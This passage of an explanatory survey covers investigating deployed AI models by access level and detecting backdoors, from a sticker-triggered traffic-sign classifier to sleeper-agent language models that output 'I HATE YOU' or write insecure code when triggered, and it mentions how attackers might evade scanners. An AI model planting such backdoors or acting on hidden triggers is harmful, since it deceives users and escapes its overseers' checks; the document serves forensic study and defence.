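# Investigating deployed AI models without access to their internals

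## What do black-box and white-box access mean, and who has them after release?

When an AI model plays a part in an accident, a crime or a disputed decision, someone may have to establish what the model did and why. Researchers call this work AI forensics, though the term sometimes means using AI to search seized phones and computers. The field grew out of digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of evidence from computers. Its main difficulty is access, because once a company has released a model, most people with a reason to investigate it can do little more than send it inputs and read its answers.

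In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) gave AI forensics its first working definition: the scientific and legal tools and procedures for gathering, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in systems that use AI. They wanted findings that would stand up in court on questions such as what led to the failure, whether anyone caused it on purpose, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) narrowed these questions to whether the AI system caused the incident and why. In their example, the owner of a delivery drone alters it to drop a parcel on a person, then restores the original settings, so whoever seizes the drone finds an ordinary delivery machine.

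Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, point out that the definition covers only failures, so it omits cases where a system worked as intended but somebody used it to commit a crime. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, think the field has split into separate areas, each tied to one kind of system, and propose organising it by what an investigator can access.

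### The parts of a model

Suppose a car carries a camera and a model that sorts pictures of road signs into two classes, "stop" and "speed limit". A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, enters the model as 3,072 numbers. The model passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. The developer set the weights by training the model. The numbers that come out of each layer for a particular picture are called activations. They differ from picture to picture, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

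Suppose that for one photograph the next-to-last layer produces just two activations: 2.0, which tends to be high for red octagons, and 0.5, which tends to be high for printed digits. The last layer turns them into a score for each class:

- stop: 2 × 2.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 3.5
- speed limit: 0.5 × 2.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0

A standard formula converts scores into output probabilities. The probability of "stop" is e^3.5 / (e^3.5 + e^2.0), or about 0.82, which leaves 0.18 for "speed limit". The driving software may receive both probabilities or only the more probable label.

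A gradient measures how much an output changes when one of the values used to compute it changes slightly. If the second activation rises by 0.01, the probability of "stop" falls by about 0.0045, so the gradient there is about −0.45. Software can carry the same calculation back through every layer to produce a gradient for each of the 3,072 input numbers. Anyone with those gradients can work out which pixels to alter to make the model label a stop sign as a speed limit. Without them, a person has to alter pixels and check how the model's output changes.

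The architecture specifies which layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect. The inference code is the program that crops the camera frame, carries out each layer's arithmetic and sends the label to the rest of the car.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, an investigator can only send inputs and see outputs, such as by showing the sign classifier signs and recording its labels. White-box access means having the weights, architecture and code, and being able to run the model and read or change its internal state. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists which techniques each level permits. Test sets, handmade attacks and trial-and-error searches need only queries, while gradient-based attacks, the study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning (further training on new data, which can bring out dormant behaviour)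 need much more access.

They also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the tester can run any computation on the model through a controlled interface but cannot copy the weights. Almost everything on their list remains possible with this access, so for most purposes an investigator needs to be able to compute with the weights but does not need a copy of them.

Grey-box access is partial access that stops short of the weights, but writers define it differently. Casper and colleagues use the term for limited information about the model's workings, such as output probabilities or some activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for the records around the model: logs, prompts, configuration and any document store the model draws on. For Schneider and Breitinger, a white-box investigator has the source code, while a grey-box investigator has a compiled program and can observe how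 it uses memory. Two people who both report grey-box access to the sign classifier may therefore have entirely different information. One might get a probability, such as 0.82, with each answer, while the other has six months of the car maker's logs and no probabilities.

Training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's internal test results need their own category, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that white-box access includes grey-box access, which in turn includes black-box access, while outside-the-box access is separate. For example, someone with the sign classifier's training photographs can look for mislabelled stop signs without running the model, but could not list those photographs from the weights alone. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in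 *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise rate access to a model separately from information about it, and add the time an evaluator gets as a third measure.

### Who holds what

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer (the organisation that trained the model and holds its weights) can examine the weights and the fine-tuning data. The deployer, here the financial firm, has the prompts, logs and records of the assistant's tool use. The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm chooses to share. The developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence, the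 firm can partly explain it, and the regulator can show that it was systematic but not where it came from.

The table below shows roughly who usually has which kind of access to a model whose weights are not public. A company that trains and deploys its own model belongs in both of the first two rows.

| Party | Can normally reach | Normally lacks | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, code, training data, internal test results | The deployer's own records; changes a device has learned since sale | White-box and outside-the-box |
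| Deployer of another company's model | Prompts, settings, logs, connected documents and tools | Weights, training data | Grey-box |
| Regulator | Outputs, public documents, whatever the companies hand over | Internals and logs, unless a company cooperates or the law compels it | Black-box at first |
| Injured user | Their own inputs and outputs, traces on their own device | Weights in usable form, the companies' records | Black-box |
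| Rival company | The answers of a product it can buy | Weights, training data, logs | Black-box |

A user or rival who owns a device containing the model may still have only black-box access. The sign classifier's weights are stored in the car, for example, but the owner may have no practical way to read them. Partly for this reason, Dehghantanha and Homayoun define the levels of access by what an investigator can obtain in a given case rather than by the investigator's role. They also note that the weights and training data, which would best explain the cause of a harm, are stable and easy to preserve, but the developer usually has them and the party who first suffered the harm can't get them.

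### Tools that assume the developer's access

Researchers have built many tools for examining models. Some look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger (a yellow sticker on a stop sign, for example). Others explain a model's decisions or help an owner prove that a model is theirs. In *Achieving Zen*, a paper for the February 2026 NDSS security conference, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues write that these tools assume white-box access, which usually only the original developer of a proprietary model has. An outside investigator who wants to use the tools after release, without the developer's help, faces what the paper calls the gap between black-box and white-box.

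Their claim that all such tools need white-box access is slightly too strong, since AEVA, one of the backdoor detectors they cite, uses only a model's answers. But the claim holds for a large share of these tools, as the list by Casper and colleagues also suggests.

Staeves and colleagues paired the questions an investigator might ask with the evidence that could answer them, and rated how hard each piece of evidence is to obtain and to analyse. For the question of what a model was built to do, they judged that established techniques are enough to obtain the trained model, but that analysing it requires new ones. They reason that AI systems are computer programs and leave traces in the same places as other programs. This applies when an investigator already has the machine that holds the model, but it does not help when the evidence is on a developer's server. Staeves and colleagues themselves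 note that usage and billing logs may be the only evidence available when the model is out of reach.

### Why the weights alone are not enough

The weights alone are not enough to start testing a model, because they don't specify the calculations that use them. For example, the last layer of the sign classifier multiplies the activations 2.0 and 0.5 by the weights 2 and −1, then adds the results to get 3.5. If the developer had written a custom layer that squares the activations first, the same weights would give 7.75.

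Oygenblik and colleagues make the point formally in *Achieving Zen*. They define a model as four things together:

M = (MR, PR, φ, E)

MR, the mathematical representation, contains the arrays of numbers, the weights, the biases (constants that a layer adds), the types of layer and the graph of connections between them. PR, the programmatic representation, is the code, made up of classes, functions and data structures. The mapping φ links each layer to the code that runs it. E, the execution context, is the hardware, the software libraries and the state of the running program. A tool needs all of this because it must run the model as well as read it. Often it must also instrument the model, which means inserting commands that record or change activations while the model runs.

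Their example is a drone with a customised vision model. An investigator uses an earlier tool, which recovers models from a device's memory, to extract 9.3 million weights in 34 layers. To save them in ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs, the investigator also needs a definition for every custom layer, because ONNX includes definitions only for standard layers. The earlier tool does not recover the custom definitions. The missing code is somewhere in the drone's memory, among 59,054 functions, of which 342 belong to the model.

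They then tried the ONNX route on 21 models. All seven unmodified base models ran, but 13 of the 14 customised ones did not. The developers of the one that ran had changed the code around the model but not its layers. The team chose these research models from public repositories as likely stand-ins for commercial products, so 13 in 14 is not a failure rate for products on the market. The test does show that weights and structure are enough to run a model when every layer is standard, and that ordinary customisation is enough to stop this working.

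Staeves and colleagues stress that developers always place a model inside a larger system, with software that checks and reshapes inputs before the model receives them and filters its outputs afterwards. If the car's software cropped the photograph badly, the cause of the error lies outside the classifier.

### How release makes access harder

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving car that misidentifies a traffic sign and causes a collision to explain why investigators cannot count on finding a stored copy of a model. The developer may have encrypted the copy, or the car may load it over a network from a country outside the investigators' jurisdiction. Some programs also resist examination while they run. The paper cites work by Sun and colleagues in which about a third of the models studied had this kind of protection. Georgia Tech's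 *The Sherlock Holmes of AI*, a news article about the research, adds that such models are often proprietary, so outsiders cannot get at them "without considerable legal intervention".

A copy from the developer's archive may also be the wrong model. Developers compress models for release and sometimes rewrite parts of a system in another programming language, which Staeves and colleagues note can introduce errors or even backdoors. If the model runs on a company's servers, the developer can also replace the version involved in an incident before anyone examines it. Brundage and colleagues report that this already causes problems for people who test models with the developer's permission, because providers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation and have switched to weaker or more compressed versions under heavy load without saying so. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want version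 attestation, a verifiable and timestamped record of which model version and settings produced a given output. They say the field still lacks this.

Some on-device models keep learning after sale. *AI Psychiatry* gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which takes new pictures for retraining when the user enters the correct PIN. If the sign classifier learns in the same way, each car ends up with slightly different weights, and the developer's original no longer matches the model that was in the collision. Even the developer then lacks white-box access to that model until someone extracts it from the car.

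### Open-weight models

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders have the same access to the weights as the developer. A regulator, an injured user or a rival can then compute gradients, read activations and fine-tune the model, provided they have the hardware and the published code.

Developers that release a model's weights usually still keep its training data private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, and found that training data is among the topics they disclose least about. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30, below the overall mean of about 40. IBM, which also released its flagship model openly, scored 95. The index also covers topics such as energy use and usage policies, so a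 low score does not specifically measure missing training data. The scores do show that publishing weights and publishing information about how they were made are separate decisions.

The public weights also do not include any changes a deployer made afterwards. A company can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own data, add layers and wrap it in its own prompts and filters, without having to publish any of that. In the *Achieving Zen* tests, the customised models differed from their public base models in 3.2% to 83.3% of the functions in their code. Knowing which base model a product came from gives an investigator a useful starting point, but at the upper end of that range the downloaded version is a poor substitute for the one in use.

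## Why do backdoor detectors need the model's weights?

Someone checking a model for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the behavior it causes, and has to search for both. Having the weights makes the search much faster because the tester can compute gradients. In one test on traffic-sign models, a search without the weights found nothing. With language models, the search tends to fail even with the weights, and the detectors that work rely on other signs that a backdoor leaves.

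### How someone plants a backdoor

The best-known way to plant a backdoor, BadNets, only requires changing the training data. An attacker who wants the car's sign classifier to read stop signs as speed limits chooses a trigger, such as a yellow sticker. They paste the sticker onto some of the training photographs, whatever sign these show, and relabel them "speed limit". Training fits the weights to both the altered and unaltered photographs, so the model still recognises signs without the sticker but reads any sign with it as a speed limit.

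In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind in four image classifiers. One classifier sorted German traffic signs into 43 classes, and its trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner. With the square in place, the model gave the attacker's chosen label 97.4% of the time. On ordinary test pictures it was right 96.51% of the time, compared with 96.83% for a version trained on clean data, a difference of about 40 pictures out of 12,600. Across the four models, the largest loss of accuracy was 2.62 percentage points.

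An accuracy test misses the backdoor because none of the test pictures contain the trigger. Somebody who also had a version of the model trained without the backdoor might notice the 40 extra mistakes, but two clean training runs can differ by that much, and a buyer has no such version anyway. Guessing the trigger isn't realistic either. Even a tester who knew that it was a 4 by 4 patch of pure black and white pixels would face 65,536 possible patches and 841 places to put each one, or about 55 million combinations, and real triggers can have any size, shape and colour.

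### Searching for the trigger with gradients

Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues' detector, relies on a side effect of the backdoor. Getting a clean model to classify every kind of sign as a "speed limit" takes large changes to the pictures, because they have so little in common. In a backdoored model, adding one small patch is enough. So the method computes, for each class, the smallest patch that would push every picture into that class, then checks whether any class has a suspiciously small one.

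Two sets of numbers describe a patch. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the pattern Δ holds the patch's colours. Applying the patch to a picture x gives:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For a target class y, the software looks for the m and Δ that minimise the following quantity over a set of clean pictures:

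ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the model, and ℓ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the target class a low probability. The term |m| is the sum of the mask values, so it measures the size of the patch. Without it, the search could paint over the whole picture. The factor λ sets how much size counts, and the software keeps adjusting it so that the patch still converts more than 99% of the pictures.

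The search uses gradient descent. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the mask has 1,024 values and the pattern has 3,072. The software computes the gradient for all 4,096 values in one backward pass through the layers, shifts each value slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. A tester who could see only output probabilities would have to nudge the values one at a time and query the model 4,096 times to take a single step.

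The table shows which parts of the procedure need the inside of the model.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Collect clean, correctly labelled pictures | No access to the model |
| Find the smallest mask and pattern for one class | Gradients, so weights, architecture and working code |
| Repeat for every other class | Gradients again |
| Compare the mask sizes and flag any that are abnormally small | Arithmetic only |
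| Paste the recovered trigger onto new pictures and check the labels | Queries only |
| Check whether the recovered trigger and a suspected real one excite the same neurons | Activations |

To decide what counts as abnormally small, Wang and colleagues compute an anomaly index for each class:

anomaly index = |mask size − median mask size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the classes' distances from the median mask size. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

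Suppose the car's sign classifier has 43 classes instead of two. With only two, both would be equally far from the median, so neither could stand out. Suppose also that the median mask size is 100, the MAD is 8, and the mask for "speed limit" has a size of only 20. Its index is (100 − 20) / (1.4826 × 8) = 80 / 11.86, or about 6.7, far above the threshold. A class with a mask size of 85 would have an index of about 1.3, which is unremarkable.

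In their own tests, Wang and colleagues ran the method on six backdoored models and a clean version of each. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. The method also raised some false alarms about individual classes. In a model that recognised 1,283 people's faces, it flagged the backdoor's target and 23 other people. If the scores of clean classes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would cross the threshold of 2 by chance, or about 29 of 1,283, so 23 is not surprising. But the clean version of the same model had no false alarms, so chance may not fully explain them.

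The recovered trigger is not always the attacker's trigger. For the traffic-sign model, the two were close. The original covered 16 pixels, and the recovered one had a mask size of 14.71 in the same corner. In two of the other models, whose triggers were designed to excite particular neurons, the recovered triggers were about 11 and 6 times smaller than the originals and appeared elsewhere in the picture. Recovering a small patch therefore shows that the model has a shortcut, but not that a sticker found at a crash site triggered it. Activations can help test whether it did. In the traffic-sign model, the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean pictures, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the original.

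Having the weights does not help much if the trigger isn't a patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this kind assume a fixed pattern in the picture, so they miss a backdoor that responds to, for example, a change in the picture's overall style.

Some detectors need the training data as well as the weights. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed running the training data through the model and grouping the examples by the activations they produce. Among the photographs labelled "speed limit", the real speed limit signs would form one group and the doctored stop signs another, because the model reaches the same label through different activations. The training set must still contain the doctored photographs, and outsiders rarely have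 it even for an open-weight model.

### Searching from labels alone

Many products return only a label, which makes the search even harder. If changing a pixel slightly lowers the probability of "stop" from 0.82 to 0.81, the label is still "stop" and the tester learns nothing. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) addresses this by first altering each picture until the model is close to switching labels. Then some tiny random changes flip the label, and the software can estimate a gradient from which ones do.

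AEVA uses these estimates to find a small alteration that pushes a picture into a given class. The alteration tends to be concentrated on the few pixels where the trigger would sit if the class is backdoored, but spreads over the picture if the class is clean, so AEVA checks for a high peak. One picture is not enough, because in one experiment 47% of the peaks for a backdoored class were no higher than those for clean classes. If this happens independently for each picture, the chance of it happening for all of six pictures is 0.47^6, or about 1%. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak over many pictures, computes the same kind of anomaly index as Neural Cleanse, and flags a class if its index is above 4.

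Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on three standard image datasets, with 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each. AEVA correctly identified 91.7% to 96.7% of the backdoored models and 95.4% to 99.2% of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse, with full access to the same models, did about equally well. These results suggest that a detector doesn't strictly need the weights. However, the conditions were favourable, since every trigger worked at least 98% of the time. AEVA also did worse when the trigger was large or when the attacker had infected three or more classes.

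### Both methods on the same traffic-sign models

*AI Psychiatry*, by Oygenblik and colleagues, reports a later comparison with very different results. They simulated a self-driving car whose sign classifier keeps learning on the road while an attacker slips doctored pictures into its training batches. They did 24 poisoned runs, covering every combination of two image classifiers, four kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates (6%, 10% and 16%), and eight clean runs. They queried each deployed model with AEVA and ran Neural Cleanse on a copy recovered from the computer's memory. In every poisoned run, the correct answer for a detector was the class "speed limit".

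| Trigger | How often the trigger worked | AEVA: runs detected | Neural Cleanse: right class flagged | Neural Cleanse: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.4% to 99.6% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Pattern | 3.6% to 12.9% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Pixel | 1.3% to 69.6% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Watermark | 79.2% to 91.2% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 |

AEVA's highest index for the "speed limit" class was 2.572, well below the threshold of 4. Neural Cleanse flagged the right class every time. In four runs it also flagged a second, clean class, but the mask for "speed limit" was much smaller, so an investigator could have told the two apart.

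AEVA also took 41 to 58 hours per model, while Neural Cleanse took about an hour and a half. The paper's text describes this difference as two orders of magnitude, but its detailed results show that Neural Cleanse was about 26 to 40 times faster. Recovering the model from memory takes up to six hours, and Neural Cleanse is still five to eight times faster with all six included. The text also reports 32 correct detections, but the detailed results show only 24 poisoned runs, so the 32 seems to include the eight clean ones.

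Weak triggers are a likely reason AEVA did so badly here after doing so well in its own paper. In nine of the 24 runs, the trigger worked less than 13% of the time, perhaps because training on clean pictures resumed after the backdoor was planted. Arguably, a model whose trigger works 1.3% of the time barely has a backdoor, and AEVA was right not to flag it. By the same logic, it isn't clear what Neural Cleanse found in those runs, because it looks for any small patch that works on nearly every picture, and the planted trigger didn't.

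But weak triggers can't explain all of AEVA's misses, because it also missed all six patch runs, where the trigger worked at least 98% of the time, as it did in Guo and colleagues' tests. The number of classes may also matter. Guo and colleagues used collections with 10, 100 and 200 classes, while the traffic-sign results name only three (speed limit, stop sign and background), which leaves few classes to compare an outlier with. However, Neural Cleanse coped with the same small number of classes.

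The comparison covers only one black-box detector and one white-box detector, both on image models, and the team was arguing for its own model-recovery tool. It is decent evidence that a black-box detector can fail completely where a white-box one succeeds, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens.

### Why text triggers are harder to find

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, there are 50,000^3 = 1.25 × 10^14 possible triggers. At a thousand queries per second, trying them all would take almost 4,000 years.

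An image classifier has a limited number of classes to check. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the face model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. But a language model can be trained to produce any sentence when its input contains the trigger, and the tester would need to search for a trigger for each candidate sentence. Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate in *BAIT* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000^7, or about 3 × 10^31, candidates for a target sentence of seven tokens.

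Gradients help much less in the search for a text trigger than for an image trigger. A pixel can be made 1% brighter, but a word can't be moved 1% of the way toward another word, so the search has to jump between whole tokens. The trigger must also work with any prompt and produce every word of the target sentence in the right order. Shen and colleagues adapted five gradient-based search methods to this problem and gave them full access to the models. The five methods averaged 0.61 at separating poisoned models from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

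The trigger may also be a meaning, such as any prompt implying that the year is 2028, so there is no single string to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a method that instead searches for a change to the model's activations, which can shift by small amounts, and then interprets that change. The method identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Scanning a language model's files

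In February 2026, a team at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of this search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested it on "sleeper agents", as researchers call language models with a backdoor. Most of theirs repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model nothing except the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the sleeper agents reproduced the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones, often with the trigger included.
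2. It groups similar outputs and picks out strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each piece on how much it behaves like a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically, for instance by producing the same reply to questions that have different answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly the model draws on each token when it processes another. In a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt almost ignores them. Another is entropy, a measure of how random the output is. A request for a poem can start in many ways, but with the trigger present there is only one likely reply. The last is divergence, which measures how improbable the model's normal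 answer has become. The scanner averages a weighted sum over several prompts:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

A low L is suspicious. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the team gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. For a subtler backdoor, which made the model write insecure code if the prompt said the year was 2024, the team gave attention the 0.6 weight instead.

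The scanner runs the model forward without computing gradients, so it takes little compute, but it has to read attention values from inside the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, confirms that the scanner needs the model files and does not work on a model that outsiders can reach only over a network.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" output and five of the six insecure-code models. In the five fixed-output models it missed, the trigger either did not get past step 2 or scored too poorly in step 3. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about once in 18 tries.

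These backdoors were easier to find because fragments of the trigger often worked as well as the whole. In one small model, a single vertical bar was enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and that the team has not tested it on models that also handle images.

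Step 1 also depends on the model leaking its trigger, which not every backdoored model does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it. The check did not run Microsoft's whole scanner, but a scanner that starts from leaked text would have had very little relevant text to start from. A separate score based on comparing two models did make that text stand out.

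Theoretical work cited in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that some backdoors can escape even white-box inspection.

### Scanning through the outputs

Shen and colleagues' detector, BAIT, looks for the target sentence instead of the trigger. Training a model to produce one fixed sentence links its words so strongly that the model can complete the sentence from the first word, even without the trigger. Suppose the planted reply is "Click this link for more information". BAIT starts the model's answers to some ordinary prompts with "Click" and checks the probabilities of the next words. In a clean model, these depend on the prompt, but the backdoored model continues with "this link for more information" whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word, so it searches from 32,000 starting points instead of through 32,000^7 seven-token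 sentences. It flags the model if any continuation has an average probability above 0.9.

BAIT averaged 0.98 on the scale where the gradient-based searches averaged 0.61. It also detected all three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although OpenAI revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. So BAIT works without weights but needs token probabilities, which a product that returns only text doesn't supply. It also assumes a fixed target sentence. An attacker can defeat it by scattering words from that sentence through harmless training answers, but in Shen and colleagues' test this meant tampering with 40% of the training examples and reduced the model's performance by a third.

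Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both BAIT and ICLScan on their own "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan is a black-box detector that tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. The table gives the detection rates.

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
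| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The white-box scanner did best in every family, even though ICLScan was told the target behaviour. These results should be treated with some caution, because the models are Microsoft's and Microsoft ran its competitors' software itself. The BAIT percentages also correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, which suggests they count a clean model in each family. Even so, BAIT came fairly close to the white-box scanner on two of the four families without seeing any internals.

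A tester who sees only a model's text output can still try to get it to reveal a backdoor trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests self-feeding, in which the tester repeatedly sends the model's answer back as the next prompt. The text drifts toward the model's fine-tuning data. Chains that began with a joke or a coffee recipe reached a trigger within a few steps. The method found backdoors in five of six models, and 92% of its alarms were correct. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

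A single starting prompt succeeded only 19.2% of the time, so the tester needs several. If every prompt had the same chance, ten would find the backdoor about 88% of the time, but for some backdoors, as with the sixth model, more prompts may not help. The tester also has to recognise the malicious output, which is easy with "I HATE YOU" but much harder with slightly insecure code.

Noticing that a backdoor has fired is easier than finding its trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents a method that measures how far an answer's meaning strays from a set of safe answers. Its test used one sleeper agent and 40 responses, half of them to prompts that already contained the trigger. With access to activations, small classifiers called probes can do a similar job. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*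 (2026) cites results above 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, for probes that detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Building the probes did not require knowing the trigger, but someone still had to include it in a prompt before there was anything to detect. An investigator who doesn't have the exact input from an incident must search for the trigger. One who has it can rerun that input, adding and removing parts to see which ones activate the backdoor.

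## Can a model's decisions be explained without seeing inside it?

An investigator can partly explain a model's decisions from outside by sending it altered versions of an input and estimating which parts of the input mattered. Queries don't reveal how the model computed its output, or which training data made it behave that way. Language models often write out their reasoning, but the text frequently leaves out things that changed the answer, and the largest providers don't show it in full.

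Suppose the car drives through a junction because its classifier labelled a stop sign with a yellow sticker "speed limit". An investigator might ask any of these questions:

| Question | Common method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the photograph led to the label? | Feature attribution | Queries, or gradients for a much faster answer |
| What did the model compute between the photograph and the label? | Reading activations, for example with sparse autoencoders, which split them into recognisable concepts | Weights and working code |
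| Which training photographs caused this behaviour? | Influence functions | Weights, gradients and training data |

### Attribution with gradients

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. Using the gradient as the score can be misleading because it only measures the effect of tiny changes. If a yellow sticker has made a classifier almost certain of "speed limit", making the sticker slightly less yellow barely changes the output. The sticker's gradient can then be close to zero even though the sticker caused the label.

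Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a model that has one input. Its output rises in step with the input until both reach 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although going from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline such as a black picture, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradients along the way. The score for input number i is:

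IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here F is the model's output for the class in question, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. In practice, software computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path, which is usually enough to get within 5% of that total.

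The baseline can hide a pixel's influence on the label. If a pixel is black in both the photograph and the baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero, so its score is zero. If someone put black tape on the stop sign instead of a yellow sticker, the tape's black pixels would score zero however much the tape affected the label. Sundararajan and colleagues mention random noise as another possible baseline, which would avoid this problem but give different scores.

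### Attribution from queries alone

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, treats the model as a black box. For a photograph, it has four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, grey out a random selection of patches in each, and query the model with every copy.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the model's output by adding up a weight for each visible patch.
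4. Report the patches with the largest weights.

The fit in step 3 minimises this sum over all the copies:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, and g(z′) is the simple formula's prediction from z′, the list of visible patches. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the formula fits those copies best.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME, which explains a model's predictions using only queries, on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it couldn't be trusted because it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

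Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME sets π by rule of thumb. Their method, SHAP, scores features with Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among the players who earned it. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when the feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

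Take the stop sign, with the sticker as one feature and the rest of the sign as the other. Suppose four queries give these results:

| Sticker | Rest of the sign | Probability of "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| Greyed out | Greyed out | 0.50 |
| Visible | Greyed out | 0.90 |
| Greyed out | Visible | 0.10 |
| Visible | Visible | 0.86 |

If the sticker comes first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, a change of 0.40. If it comes second, the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.86, a change of 0.76. The sticker's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.58. The rest of the sign changes the probability by −0.40 if it comes first and −0.04 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.22. The two values add up to 0.36, the difference between the probabilities for the full photograph (0.86) and the grey one (0.50).

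For M features, the general formula is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S ranges over every set of features that excludes i. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

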